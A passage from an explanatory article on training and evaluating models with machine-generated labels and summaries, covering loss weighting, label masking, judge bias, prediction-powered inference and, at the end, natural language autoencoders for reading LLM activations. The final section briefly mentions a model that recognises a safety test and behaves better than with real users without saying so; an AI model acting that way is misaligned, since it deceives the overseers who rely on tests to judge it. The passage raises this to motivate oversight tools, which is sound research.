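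In the batch of three scans from the start, scan C had clear lungs and the invented summary "cough due to pneumonia". Giving scan C a weight of 0.3 reduces its pull toward that summary from 0.76 to 0.23. But if scan B has a weight of 0.9, it is pushed away from the same summary almost as strongly, at 0.22. This happens to be right for scan B, which also shows clear lungs, but a scan from a patient who really had pneumonia would be pushed away too. Accurate summaries can cause the same problem when two patients have the same disease, but it will happen more often if the generator writes the same filler for hundreds of notes that contain little information.

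One remedy is to weight the wrong answers as well:

$$-c_i\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}+\sum_{j\neq i}c_j\,e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between scan $i$ and summary $j$. A summary with a weight of zero then has no effect on any scan. Che and colleagues didn't test this version.

### Why SurgLIME's encoders were mostly frozen

SurgLIME's video encoder, PL-Stitch, was pretrained on surgical videos without any text. If all its weights were trained further, false captions might damage what it had learned, so Che and colleagues froze the original weights of both the video and text encoders and trained small LoRA adapters. They also trained new layers that combine the video frames and map the video and text embeddings into a shared space.

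Training on the captions didn't damage the video encoder. Che and colleagues trained a simple classifier on its features to identify the phase in each frame. On AutoLaparo, accuracy was 79.9% with the original encoder and 80.7% after training on the captions. On Cholec80, it was 80.4% before and 80.6% after. They don't report results for fully trainable encoders, so we don't know how much damage freezing prevented.

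Freezing layers protects existing knowledge, but the student can still learn new mistakes. If the frozen features already distinguish one clinic's scans from the rest, the new layers can learn to associate those scans with "right".

### What weighting does to a systematic error

Suppose a clinic has 80 left-sided scans that the student can recognise as a group. The notes for 20 of them give the side, and their summaries correctly have "left". The other 60 notes don't, and the generator writes "right". If the summaries with "left" have a total weight of $W_L$ and those with "right" have a total of $W_R$, the student minimises

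$$-W_L\log p-W_R\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is its probability of "left" for these scans. The minimum is at $p=W_L/(W_L+W_R)$.

| Weight of each correct summary | Weight of each guess | Student's probability of "left" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 53% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 23% |

A weight of 0.3 barely corrects the student's answer. Leaving the guesses out works much better. If "right" is the more predictable word, weighting by a score like PubMedBERT's could make the student slightly worse than using no weights, as the last row shows. If none of the 80 notes gives the side, $W_L$ is zero, so the student learns "right" with any positive weight.

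The weight therefore has to depend on something besides the wording. For the hospital, the obvious choice is whether the note supports the claim. *Entity-Faithful Repair of Synthetic Supervision for Zero-Shot Image Captioning* (2026) uses the image instead. After repairing the generated captions, the method searches a text collection for the captions that best fit each image, then gives more weight to repaired captions that are close in meaning to the retrieved ones. This could reduce the weight of plausible captions that don't fit the image, though it may also reduce the weight of true but unusual ones.

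A model can also learn the weights from the task. *Boosting Knowledge Graph-based Recommendations through Confidence-Aware Augmentation with Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to add facts about products, such as their categories, to a recommender's database. The recommender learns a confidence for each fact, which affects how much the fact counts and how likely it is to be dropped at random during training. Because the confidence depends partly on how well the system predicts purchases, a false fact can lose influence even if the language model repeats it consistently.

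This wouldn't work for a student that trains only by matching summaries. The student would learn to favour the summaries that are easiest to match, and a false "right" in the summary of every scan from one clinic is very easy to match. The hospital would need a second training signal, such as confirmed diagnoses.

### Masking by type of error

If a whole summary gets a single weight, its correct and incorrect parts count equally. When the generator writes separate labels, training can ignore the suspicious ones and keep the rest. Merdjanovska and colleagues trained students to find names in text, and built a method for choosing during training which words' labels to ignore.

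Suppose the student is learning to find chemical names, and the generator labels "lithium" as "not a name". The method first checks whether the student's prediction disagrees with that label. If the student also predicts "not a name", the label stays in the loss. If the student predicts "chemical", the method treats the label as a suspected miss.

The next step is to measure the student's *confidence*, the highest probability it gives to any label. The method collects these scores for all the suspected misses and fits a *mixture model*, which treats them as coming from two overlapping groups, one of mostly correct labels and one of mostly wrong labels. Each group follows a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. The point where a score is equally likely to belong to either group gives a threshold $\tau$. (In the experiments, the cutoff was a probability of 0.3 instead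 of one half.)

The last step applies a *mask*:

$$w=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if student and label disagree and confidence}\le\tau\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training ignores any label with a mask of 0. With a threshold of 0.4, training would ignore the label for "lithium" if the student's confidence in "chemical" was 0.35 but keep it if the confidence was 0.9. This looks backwards, because a confident disagreement seems like better evidence that the label is wrong. Merdjanovska and colleagues don't explain the choice, so a team that adopts the method should also test the opposite rule.

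The method masks nothing for the first 150 training steps, because an untrained student's predictions differ from almost all the targets. It then applies a preset threshold, which it recalculates after the first, third and sixth of ten passes through the data.

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared a single rule for all disagreements with separate rules for different kinds. One of the separate rules masks only suspected misses, and another masks only suspected errors in words that the generator labelled as names. The table gives a small student's F1 scores, averaged over three sets of generated labels per dataset.

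| Dataset | No masking | One rule for all errors | Suspected misses only | Suspected wrong names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 69.6 | 64.4 | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| NoiseBench | 73.7 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
| OntoNotes | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Wikigold | 62.2 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 63.2 |

The single rule reduced F1 on BC5CDR by more than five points, while masking only suspected misses raised it by about one. With a larger student, the single rule reduced F1 on OntoNotes by ten points. Merdjanovska and colleagues think the single rule fails because most words aren't names and the student's confidence follows different patterns for names and other words, so a shared threshold masks many correct labels and keeps many wrong ones.

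Using both specific rules together, each with its own threshold, scored 67.2 on BC5CDR, which was also worse than no masking, because it removed too many labels for the student to learn the task well.

In nine of the twelve sets of labels behind these averages, the best rule targeted the generator's most common kind of error. In one set for Wikigold, 64% of the errors were invented names, and a rule aimed at those raised F1 from 60.2 to 64.8, the largest gain among the twelve. A team can use its gold sample to find its generator's most common kind of error. For teams without a gold sample, Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend masking suspected misses.

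Masking can lower scores when the labels are good. With clean labels on NoiseBench, F1 fell from 89.9 to 89.3 when the method masked suspected misses, and to 84.8 with the single rule. Masking can also make training fail. With the larger student and NoiseBench's expert labels, masking suspected misses gave an average F1 of 60.2 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 42.5. Those figures are consistent with two normal runs and one that scored close to zero.

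The method can't find a systematic error once the student has learned it, because the student's prediction then matches the wrong label. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured this limit using the true labels. Masking every wrong label brought the student close to its performance with clean labels, but masking only the wrong labels that differed from the student's predictions helped less. In the clinic where every summary has "right", masking could help only if the student had learned to recognise left-sided fluid from other clinics' scans and hadn't yet learned this clinic's pattern.

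In the hospital example, the team would suspect a miss when the student detects fluid in a scan but the summary doesn't mention any. If the student predicts each finding separately, the team can ignore the "no fluid" label and train on the scan's other labels. A student that matches whole summaries has no separate label to ignore, so the team would have to edit the summary and embed it again.

### Writing several summaries

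Another approach is to have the generator write several summaries and to train the model on all of them. ProEx, the recommender by Zhang and colleagues mentioned earlier, uses four profiles of each shopper and product. GPT-3.5 writes the first profile, uses it to list likes and dislikes and infer further preferences, and then writes the other three in different words.

During training, ProEx combines the profiles' embeddings $c_1,\dots,c_4$ in random proportions:

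$$\tilde c=\theta_1c_1+\theta_2c_2+\theta_3c_3+\theta_4c_4,\qquad \theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3+\theta_4=1$$

The method makes several mixtures of each shopper's profiles and adds a penalty when the loss varies between mixtures. This pushes the recommender toward relying on what the profiles have in common. When making recommendations, it uses the plain average of the profiles.

The table gives the share of relevant products in the top 20 recommendations. The middle row shows the better of two versions of Ren and colleagues' single-profile method, with the same basic recommender, generator and text encoder.

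| Profiles | Amazon books (%) | Yelp (%) | Steam games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 11.6 | 13.5 |
| One | 14.8 | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| Four (ProEx) | 15.3 | 13.1 | 14.7 |

ProEx improved on the recommender without profiles by 9 to 13%, but on the single-profile method by only 3 to 6%. The two methods also use the profiles differently, so the extra text may not account for all of the 3 to 6% gain.

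Zhang and colleagues got the best performance with four or five profiles, and they suggest that larger numbers add noise. When they tried each profile alone, one of the new ones clearly hurt performance, perhaps because GPT-3.5 had lost some of the original meaning while rewording it.

Averaging reduces some errors but not others. Suppose each profile's embedding equals the correct one plus a shared error $b$ and an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of the average of $K$ profiles is

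$$\lVert b\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

Using four profiles cuts the random part to a quarter and leaves the shared part unchanged. In ProEx the shared part could be large, because the same model writes all four profiles and bases the new ones on the original. If the original describes a science fiction reader as a fan of popular thrillers, the others may well repeat this mistake. The penalty on variation would then encourage the recommender to rely on it.

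Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the original profile made no sense. The new profiles contained a lot of new information, which the researchers count as an improvement. But they don't check this information against the shopper's history, and some of it could be invented.

Disagreement between summaries can still be a useful warning. *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) found that when an image's captions differed more, the rank of the right image varied more from one caption to another. Its method matches the image to the meaning its captions share. With generated summaries, that shared meaning would include any error the generator makes every time. Using generators from different families could reduce this problem, unless they all make the same guess when the source has little detail.

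### Weighting single words

Weights can also apply to individual words, so that a doubtful detail doesn't reduce the influence of the whole caption. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried this early on for a model that generates images from text, in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* They used GPT-4o to mark false words in 1,000 captions and found that a captioning model could tend to predict these words confidently from the earlier text alone. For example, after writing "a kitchen with a", a captioning model may add "wooden table" because the phrase is common, even if the image doesn't show one. Yu and colleagues therefore gave predictable words less influence, unlike SurgLIME, which gives more influence to predictable captions.

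With captions from a model called Share-Captioner, the average score on tests of position, colour, number and other features rose from 41.5% to 43.0%. With captions from LLaVA, it rose from 38.8% to 40.3%, but the score for number fell from 21% to 12%. Each average covers 800 prompts, so a difference of 1.5 points could easily be chance. The result also depended heavily on the threshold for calling a word doubtful, and at most two of the five thresholds tested gave better results than training without weights.

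Deleting the suspicious words gave 37.8%, compared with 43.0% for weighting. Deleting isolated words breaks the sentence and may remove correct words too. Deleting a whole unsupported claim is less likely to do this damage.

More recent methods compare each word's probability with and without the image. *Decoupled Proxy Alignment* (2025) gives more weight to words that the image makes more likely. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, use a clear image and a version with so much noise that little remains visible. If a word's probability is $p$ with the clear image and $p'$ with the noisy one, its dependence on the image is

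$$d=\frac{p-p'}{\max(p,p')}$$

A word with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 scores 0.5, and a word that doesn't depend on the image scores 0.

Giving more weight to image-dependent words reduced hallucination in three of Shen and colleagues' five experiments but increased it in the other two, although one would expect it to help. Giving more weight to words with negative scores, which become more likely when the image is obscured, reduced hallucination in all five. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell by 3 to 8 percentage points, including from 57.0% to 48.8% in the experiment with the most training examples. In four of the five experiments, the models also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were there. Shen and colleagues note that words with negative scores mostly don't name objects, but it is still unclear why emphasising them helps.

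These methods disagree about which words should get more weight, so a team can't choose between them by intuition. The results also depend on which model supplies the probabilities. Shen and colleagues use the model being trained. If that model has learned to write "right" for every scan from one clinic, it will give the word a higher probability when it can see a scan from that clinic. The learned error then gets scored as if it were a detail the model had found in the image. A separate model that never trained on these summaries would be safer.

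### When to drop a summary

If the hospital knows that the note doesn't support a claim, deleting the claim is better than weighting it, as in the example with 80 left-sided scans. The rest of the summary can usually stay.

Sometimes the generated text as a whole adds nothing, and a simple template is the better choice. *Ultrasound Vision-Language Alignment via Contrastive Learning* (2026) compared template captions with longer versions written by a language model that was given the same database fields but not the image. The longer captions had a richer vocabulary but gave no consistent benefit, and they made the stronger models worse at classifying images without further training.

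Some sources are poor enough to drop before a model summarizes them. Che and colleagues removed blurred clips before sending the rest to Gemini, because a model is more likely to guess when a clip is blurred. The hospital could likewise remove notes that contain only "CT chest please".

If the errors are random, there is reason to keep more of the data. A label with error rate $\eta$ is worth roughly $(1-2\eta)^2$ of a clean one, by the earlier formula for randomly reversed labels. At an error rate of 10%, each label is worth about 64% of a clean one, so dropping such labels would waste a lot of information, but at 40% each is worth only about 4%, so dropping them loses very little.

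Dropping pairs can help even when errors are random, if a filter can identify the wrong pairs. In *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Pareek, Oh and Du (2025) analysed $n$ pairs, of which a share $\eta$ match and the rest are random mismatches. Without filtering, the student's error shrinks in proportion to $1/(\eta\sqrt n)$. If a first model trained on all the pairs is used to remove those that seem mismatched before training again, the error is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{\eta n}$, unless good pairs are very scarce. For example, if 250,000 of one million pairs match, training on everything is about as good as having 62,500 clean pairs, and filtering raises that to about 250,000, ignoring constants.

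The theory assumes simple linear encoders and random mismatches, so it doesn't cover systematic errors. A first model trained on the clinic's summaries would learn to associate the clinic's scans with "right" and would keep the pairs the hospital needs to remove.

Filtering by how badly the student fits each example can also remove correct examples. In *Hard vs. Noise*, Song, Chao and Liu (2026) found that difficult but correct purchases and mistaken ones had similar losses throughout a recommender's training. A rule that drops high losses will therefore discard some of the most informative examples, which for a hospital could be the rare diseases. Song and colleagues used a language model's judgement to separate difficult purchases from mistaken ones, but they warn that its hallucinations can also reach the recommender, so they added a step to suppress unreliable links.

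Before dropping any summaries, the hospital should count how many it would lose from each clinic and for each disease. If most of the thin notes come from one clinic, dropping their summaries could leave the student with almost no scans from that clinic's older scanner. The hospital can keep those scans by training on whatever the notes do support, or on confirmed diagnoses where it has them.

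## Testing the trained model for inherited errors

After training, the hospital has to find out whether its student learned the generator's mistakes. The easiest test, scoring the student against generated summaries of scans set aside from training, can't reveal these mistakes because those summaries contain them too.

### When the generator writes the answers

Suppose a test set has the same makeup as the earlier 1,000 scans of fluid around one lung. The generator labelled all 200 scans from one clinic "right", which was wrong for 80 of them, and it labelled 95% of the other 800 correctly. Student A has learned to answer "right" for every scan from that clinic and is correct on all the others. Student B is always correct.

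| | Agreement with the generator's labels | Agreement with the true side |
|---|---|---|
| Student A, unusual clinic | 100% | 60% |
| Student A, other clinics | 95% | 100% |
| Student A, all scans | 96% | 92% |
| Student B, all scans | 88% | 100% |

Going by the generator's labels, the hospital would choose student A.

Using a different model to label the test set helps only if it makes different mistakes from the models that labelled the training data. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small models to label web documents for 18 properties, such as educational value and commercial bias. Several leading language models wrote the training labels, and Gemini-3-Pro labelled the 3,000 test documents. The largest trained model, with 4 billion parameters, agreed with Gemini-3-Pro more closely than much larger general-purpose models did. Idahl and colleagues warn that the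 trained models and the test labels may share biases, so high agreement "could mask shared errors that human evaluation would reveal". They have used the 4-billion-parameter model to label more than three billion documents, and any shared errors would carry over into those labels.

### Judges that favour their own students

If the student writes whole reports, there may be no single correct text to compare them with, so many teams use another language model as a *judge* to grade the reports or pick the better of two. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours students trained on its own writing.

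They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. Then they had the three generators judge the students against each other on two standard sets of questions. Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that the student of generator $i$ wins when model $j$ is the judge. The leakage score for two generators is

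$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right),\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between generator and judge, using Mistral students.

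| Relationship between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, then given the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, then given new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

Passing the judge's style through an intermediate model barely reduced the bias. Mixing in other training text reduced it roughly in proportion, but there was no share of judge-styled text below which the bias disappeared.

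For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). This doesn't prove that either judge was neutral, because the score measures only how far two judges lean in opposite directions, and two judges with the same preferences would also score zero.

The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it is related to a student won't help. A small classifier could tell which generator a student had learned from 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Style seems to be part of the cause. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. These are 2024 models, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones, but choosing a judge from a different family than the generator takes little effort.

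Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) had language models compare two versions of a web page and predict which had done better in a real experiment with visitors. Judges that used different models or prompts agreed with each other at a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.74 to 0.88, but with the real results at only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A panel's 16 votes together carried about as much information as two independent votes.

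### Scoring against a gold sample

The most important test uses scans that doctors have labelled from the images, without seeing the summaries. This gold sample should exclude any scans whose summaries the hospital used to repair the generator or choose training settings. The hospital should score the student, the generator and a comparison student trained without generated text on these same scans.

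Suppose the generator is wrong on 60 of 500 gold scans. The student gives the same wrong answer on 40 of those, and the comparison student on 15. Those 15 may be hard scans, but the additional 25 suggest that the student inherited errors. Overall accuracy wouldn't show this, because two models can have similar scores and make quite different mistakes. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) found that even leading models, all with accuracy above 60%, gave different answers to 16 to 38% of the questions on a standard test.

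Counting near misses separately helps when findings are graded on a scale, such as no fluid, a little or a lot. Xu and colleagues distinguish errors of one step, which often reflect an unclear boundary between categories, from errors of two or more steps, which suggest a misunderstanding. A student model that shares many of the generator's larger errors is more worrying than one that draws the same boundary slightly differently.

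### Splitting the results by evidence

The hospital should next compare gold scans whose notes settle the side with those whose notes don't. The student never receives the notes, so it has no direct reason to do worse on either group. It probably inherited its errors from the generator if it does worse on the second group, its mistakes there lean toward the generator's usual guess, and it still agrees with the generator at a high rate. Student A shows this pattern in the unusual clinic, where it always agrees with the generator and is right only 60% of the time.

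Something other than inherited error could explain this. Doctors may write less about emergency patients, and these patients' scans may be harder to read. If so, the comparison student should also do worse on emergency patients.

Dooskin's study has a similar split. Of 336 recorded winners, 148 came from experiments where the difference between the two pages wasn't statistically significant. The judge's kappa was 0.141 on all the labels and 0.108 on the significant ones alone. Dooskin thinks the judge and the people who recorded doubtful winners relied on the same folk wisdom about web design. That explanation makes sense, but the difference between the two kappas is small enough to be chance.

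This test will miss some damage when thin notes come from all over the hospital. The student model may then name the correct side every time but be less confident when the fluid is on the left, so the hospital should compare both accuracy and confidence for each side separately.

### Probing for what the summaries left out

If no summary mentions the side, the student may lose the ability to represent it. The hospital would check this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict one attribute from the student's embeddings while the student stays fixed. It would train the probe on some of the gold scans and test it on the rest.

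If 60% of the scans show fluid on the right, always answering "right" scores 60%. If a probe scores 95% on embeddings from before the student trained on summaries but 62% on embeddings from afterwards, training has removed most of the information about which side the fluid is on, at least in a form that a simple classifier can use. The hospital would then have to add the side to the summaries or train the student on it separately.

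A high score after training is harder to interpret because the probe may be detecting something related to the attribute instead of the attribute itself, as in the experiments by Cai and colleagues. If one clinic sees mostly left-sided cases, a probe could score well by identifying the clinic, so the hospital should also test the probe within each clinic.

A probe can also locate an error. If it recovers the correct side from the embeddings for the unusual clinic but the student still answers "right", the embeddings contain the information and the student isn't using it. Retraining the student's last layer on a few hundred checked scans might fix that. Measuring how closely the embeddings match their summaries can't replace these tests, as the bunched embeddings in Katalyst showed.

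### Changing the scan but not the guess

The most direct test for a copied guess is to change the correct answer while keeping everything that prompts the guess the same. The hospital could select 50 pairs of scans from similar patients at the unusual clinic, with each pair containing one scan with fluid on the left and one with fluid on the right. The generator would write "right" for both scans, and so would a student that inherited the guess. A student that relies on the scans would give different answers within nearly every pair.

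The reverse test keeps the fluid where it is and changes the cue. The hospital could take scans from other clinics that show fluid on the left and process them to look as if they came from the older scanner. If the student's answers switch from "left" to "right", it has learned to associate the scanner with the generator's guess. Poor image quality could also cause mistakes, but it should make some answers switch from "right" to "left" as well, so the hospital should also process some scans that show fluid on the right.

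Pairs of real scans are safer than heavily edited images. Mirroring a scan moves the fluid to the other side, but it also moves the heart, and the student model might respond to the heart's position. Editing is easier for shopper profiles. A team can replace the two thrillers in a short purchase history with two cookbooks. If the recommender still suggests popular thrillers, it may be following the profile that the generator writes for everyone with a short history. The recommender could also be following general popularity, so the team should run the same test on one trained without profiles.

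### How often generated labels change a conclusion

Teams also use generated labels to calculate figures, such as the share of patients with fluid or the effect of a treatment. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies. They then used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in the UK take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

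The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. These figures average two kinds of failure. With GPT-4o's labels, 26% of the comparisons that showed no significant difference when human labels were used became significant, and 36% of the real differences disappeared or reversed. Reversals alone affected 4 to 16% of real differences, depending on the model. Newer models would probably do better, but accurate labels did not guarantee correct conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

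Yang and Wang show why by simulating a drug that causes a side effect. The drug's true effect is 1.0 on their scale.

| Errors in the labels | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more side effects in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labels gave the best estimate, because their errors didn't depend on who took the drug.

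Yang and Wang also reanalysed a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils. The effect on pupils' writing was 0.44 with human graders and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with eight language models as graders. All eight estimates were too low, so averaging them wouldn't have recovered the human result. In a second study, about Russian state television, some models reversed the original finding.

### Correcting a figure with a small sample

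A small gold sample can correct this kind of figure without anyone checking every label. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the generator's average error on the sample and subtract it from the result for the full set:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-y_i)$$

Here $\tilde f_j$ are the generator's labels on the $N$ unchecked items, $f_i$ are its labels on the $n$ checked items, and $y_i$ are people's labels on those same checked items. Suppose 10,000 generated labels are 30% positive. On a separate random sample of 500, the generator labels 31% positive and people label 25% positive. The generator's rate is 6 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 30 − 6 = 24%.

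The 95% interval has to allow for chance in both sets:

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

The first variance is that of the difference between the generator's labels and people's labels, and the second is that of the generator's labels alone. Suppose the generator made 40 false positives and 10 false negatives among the 500. The variance of the difference is $50/500-0.06^2=0.0964$, and the variance of the generator's labels is $0.3\times0.7=0.21$. The margin is 2.9 percentage points.

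| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generated labels alone | 30.0% | 29.1 to 30.9% |
| People's labels alone | 25.0% | 21.2 to 28.8% |
| Corrected | 24.0% | 21.1 to 26.9% |

The generated labels alone give the narrowest interval, and it is probably wrong.

The method assumes that the checked items are a random sample from the same population as the rest. A sample from last year doesn't meet this assumption if the hospital has since bought a new scanner, nor does a sample of only the summaries flagged as suspicious. The team also shouldn't use the 500 checked items to improve the generator's prompt, because the generator would then do better on them than on the other 10,000.

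The correction fixes the average but doesn't show which of the 10,000 labels are wrong, so it can't clean the training data. It can give a fairer estimate of the student's accuracy on a large test set. The hospital would measure how often the student agrees with the generator's labels, then use the gold sample to estimate how far that rate differs from the student's true accuracy.

With a poor generator, the correction can be worse than ignoring the generated labels. If the same 6-point difference came from 100 false positives and 70 false negatives, the margin would be 5.2 points, compared with 3.8 for people's labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing how far to rely on the generator:

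$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar y+\lambda\,(\bar{\tilde f}-\bar f)$$

The bars mark averages. A weight of $\lambda=1$ gives the original correction, and $\lambda=0$ uses only people's labels. For the better generator, the best weight is about 0.68, which gives an estimate of 24.3% with a margin of 2.5 points. For the poor generator, the best weight is about 0.14, and the margin of 3.7 points is hardly better than with people's labels alone.

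*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning how many labels people need to check. When generated labels greatly outnumber checked ones, using them reduces the number of checks needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the generator's labels and people's. The reduction is about 58% for the better generator and 3% for the poor one.

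### Checking some items more often than others

A hospital may want to check thin notes more often than detailed ones. *Design-based supervised learning*, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allows this if the team knows each item's chance of being checked and that chance is never zero. The method first trains a model to predict people's labels from the generator's labels and other known facts. It then replaces each label with

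$$\tilde y_i=g_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i-g_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the prediction, $\pi_i$ is the chance of a check, and $R_i$ is 1 if a person checked the item and 0 otherwise. The prediction for each item comes from a model that didn't train on that item.

Suppose a thin note has a 20% chance of being checked by a person, the prediction is 0.3 and the true label is 1. If a person checks the note, the new value is $0.3+0.7/0.2=3.8$. Otherwise, it stays at 0.3. The weighted average of the two values is $0.2\times3.8+0.8\times0.3=1$, the true label, although neither value makes sense as a label by itself. The average equals the true label even if the prediction is bad, but a bad prediction makes the result less precise. The team can then use these values in a regression, for example to compare clinics.

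Egami and colleagues ran a simulation in which 95% confidence intervals computed from labels that were 90% accurate contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also used labels from the language model Flan-UL2 to estimate how common each category was in 17 real datasets. In a dataset about misinformation, the uncorrected estimate was off by 9 percentage points. Correcting the estimate with 100 human labels removed the bias and gave a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone.

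Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two corrections by running regressions on four datasets. On average, both came closer to the true result than the human labels alone. Design-based supervised learning usually did better than the other correction, but on one dataset it did worse than the human labels alone, and the researchers couldn't find out why. Both methods were unstable with fewer than 200 human labels.

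Baumann and colleagues are less optimistic. In their tests, corrections greatly reduced false discoveries but raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and generated labels. With 1,000 human labels alone, conclusions were wrong about 20% of the time, which was better on average than any method that used generated labels. The studies measured different things, and an estimate can move closer to the truth without becoming statistically significant. That probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because human labels alone also give wide intervals. A team can calculate the result both ways but should decide in advance which one to report, because Baumann and colleagues could produce a false discovery for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference just by choosing among models and prompts.

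All these corrections treat the human labels as true. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the method to samples in which two people label every item and an expert reviews only some. It applies the same formula twice, first to correct the two people's labels with the expert's, and then to correct the generated labels with the result. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, as long as the two people's labels were informative.

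The expert has to review some of the items on which the two people agree, chosen at random with a known probability. If the hospital's third doctor only settles disagreements, nobody will catch the mistakes that the first two doctors both made.

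## A full case: tools that describe a model's activations in words

Doctors can check the hospital's summaries against the scans, but descriptions of what happens inside a language model are harder to check. As a language model processes text, it turns each word fragment into a list of thousands of numbers and revises the list layer by layer. The list at one layer is an *activation*. It can encode much more than the fragment itself, such as a guess about who the user is or a plan for the next line of a poem, but people can't read it directly.

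People who oversee AI systems want activations described in words because a model's written output can leave out things that affect its behaviour. For example, a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would with real users, without mentioning the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), from Anthropic, introduced a tool for this called the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). Its training starts from text written by a language model that had no access to the activations, which makes it an unusually clear case of training on a thin source.

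### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* predicts the original activation from the description alone. Chalnev independently developed a very similar design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026).

If $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, and $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstruction from the description $z$, training tries to make the squared distance $\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$ small. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

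$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. At 0.7, the error is 30% of what it would be from guessing the average.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut passages off at random points and record the activation at the last word fragment. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads each passage and lists the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write Opus's list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.

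In one example, the passage describes arrests at the Korean court in 1519 and breaks off at "Annals of the Jos". Opus wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty had to be completed and that the text that followed would probably include dialogue. Both remarks are sensible given the passage, but Opus had no evidence of what the other model was doing with it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases. They used mostly ordinary text instead of chat transcripts, hoping to give Opus less reason to speculate about an assistant's thoughts, but they didn't study the biases carefully. Opus's style of short paragraphs with topic headings persists through the rest of training.

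The second stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The verbalizer's reward is

$$r(h,z)=-\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those that score above the group's average. A penalty for straying too far from the verbalizer's starting behaviour helps keep the text readable. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions during this stage, which needs no text from Opus.

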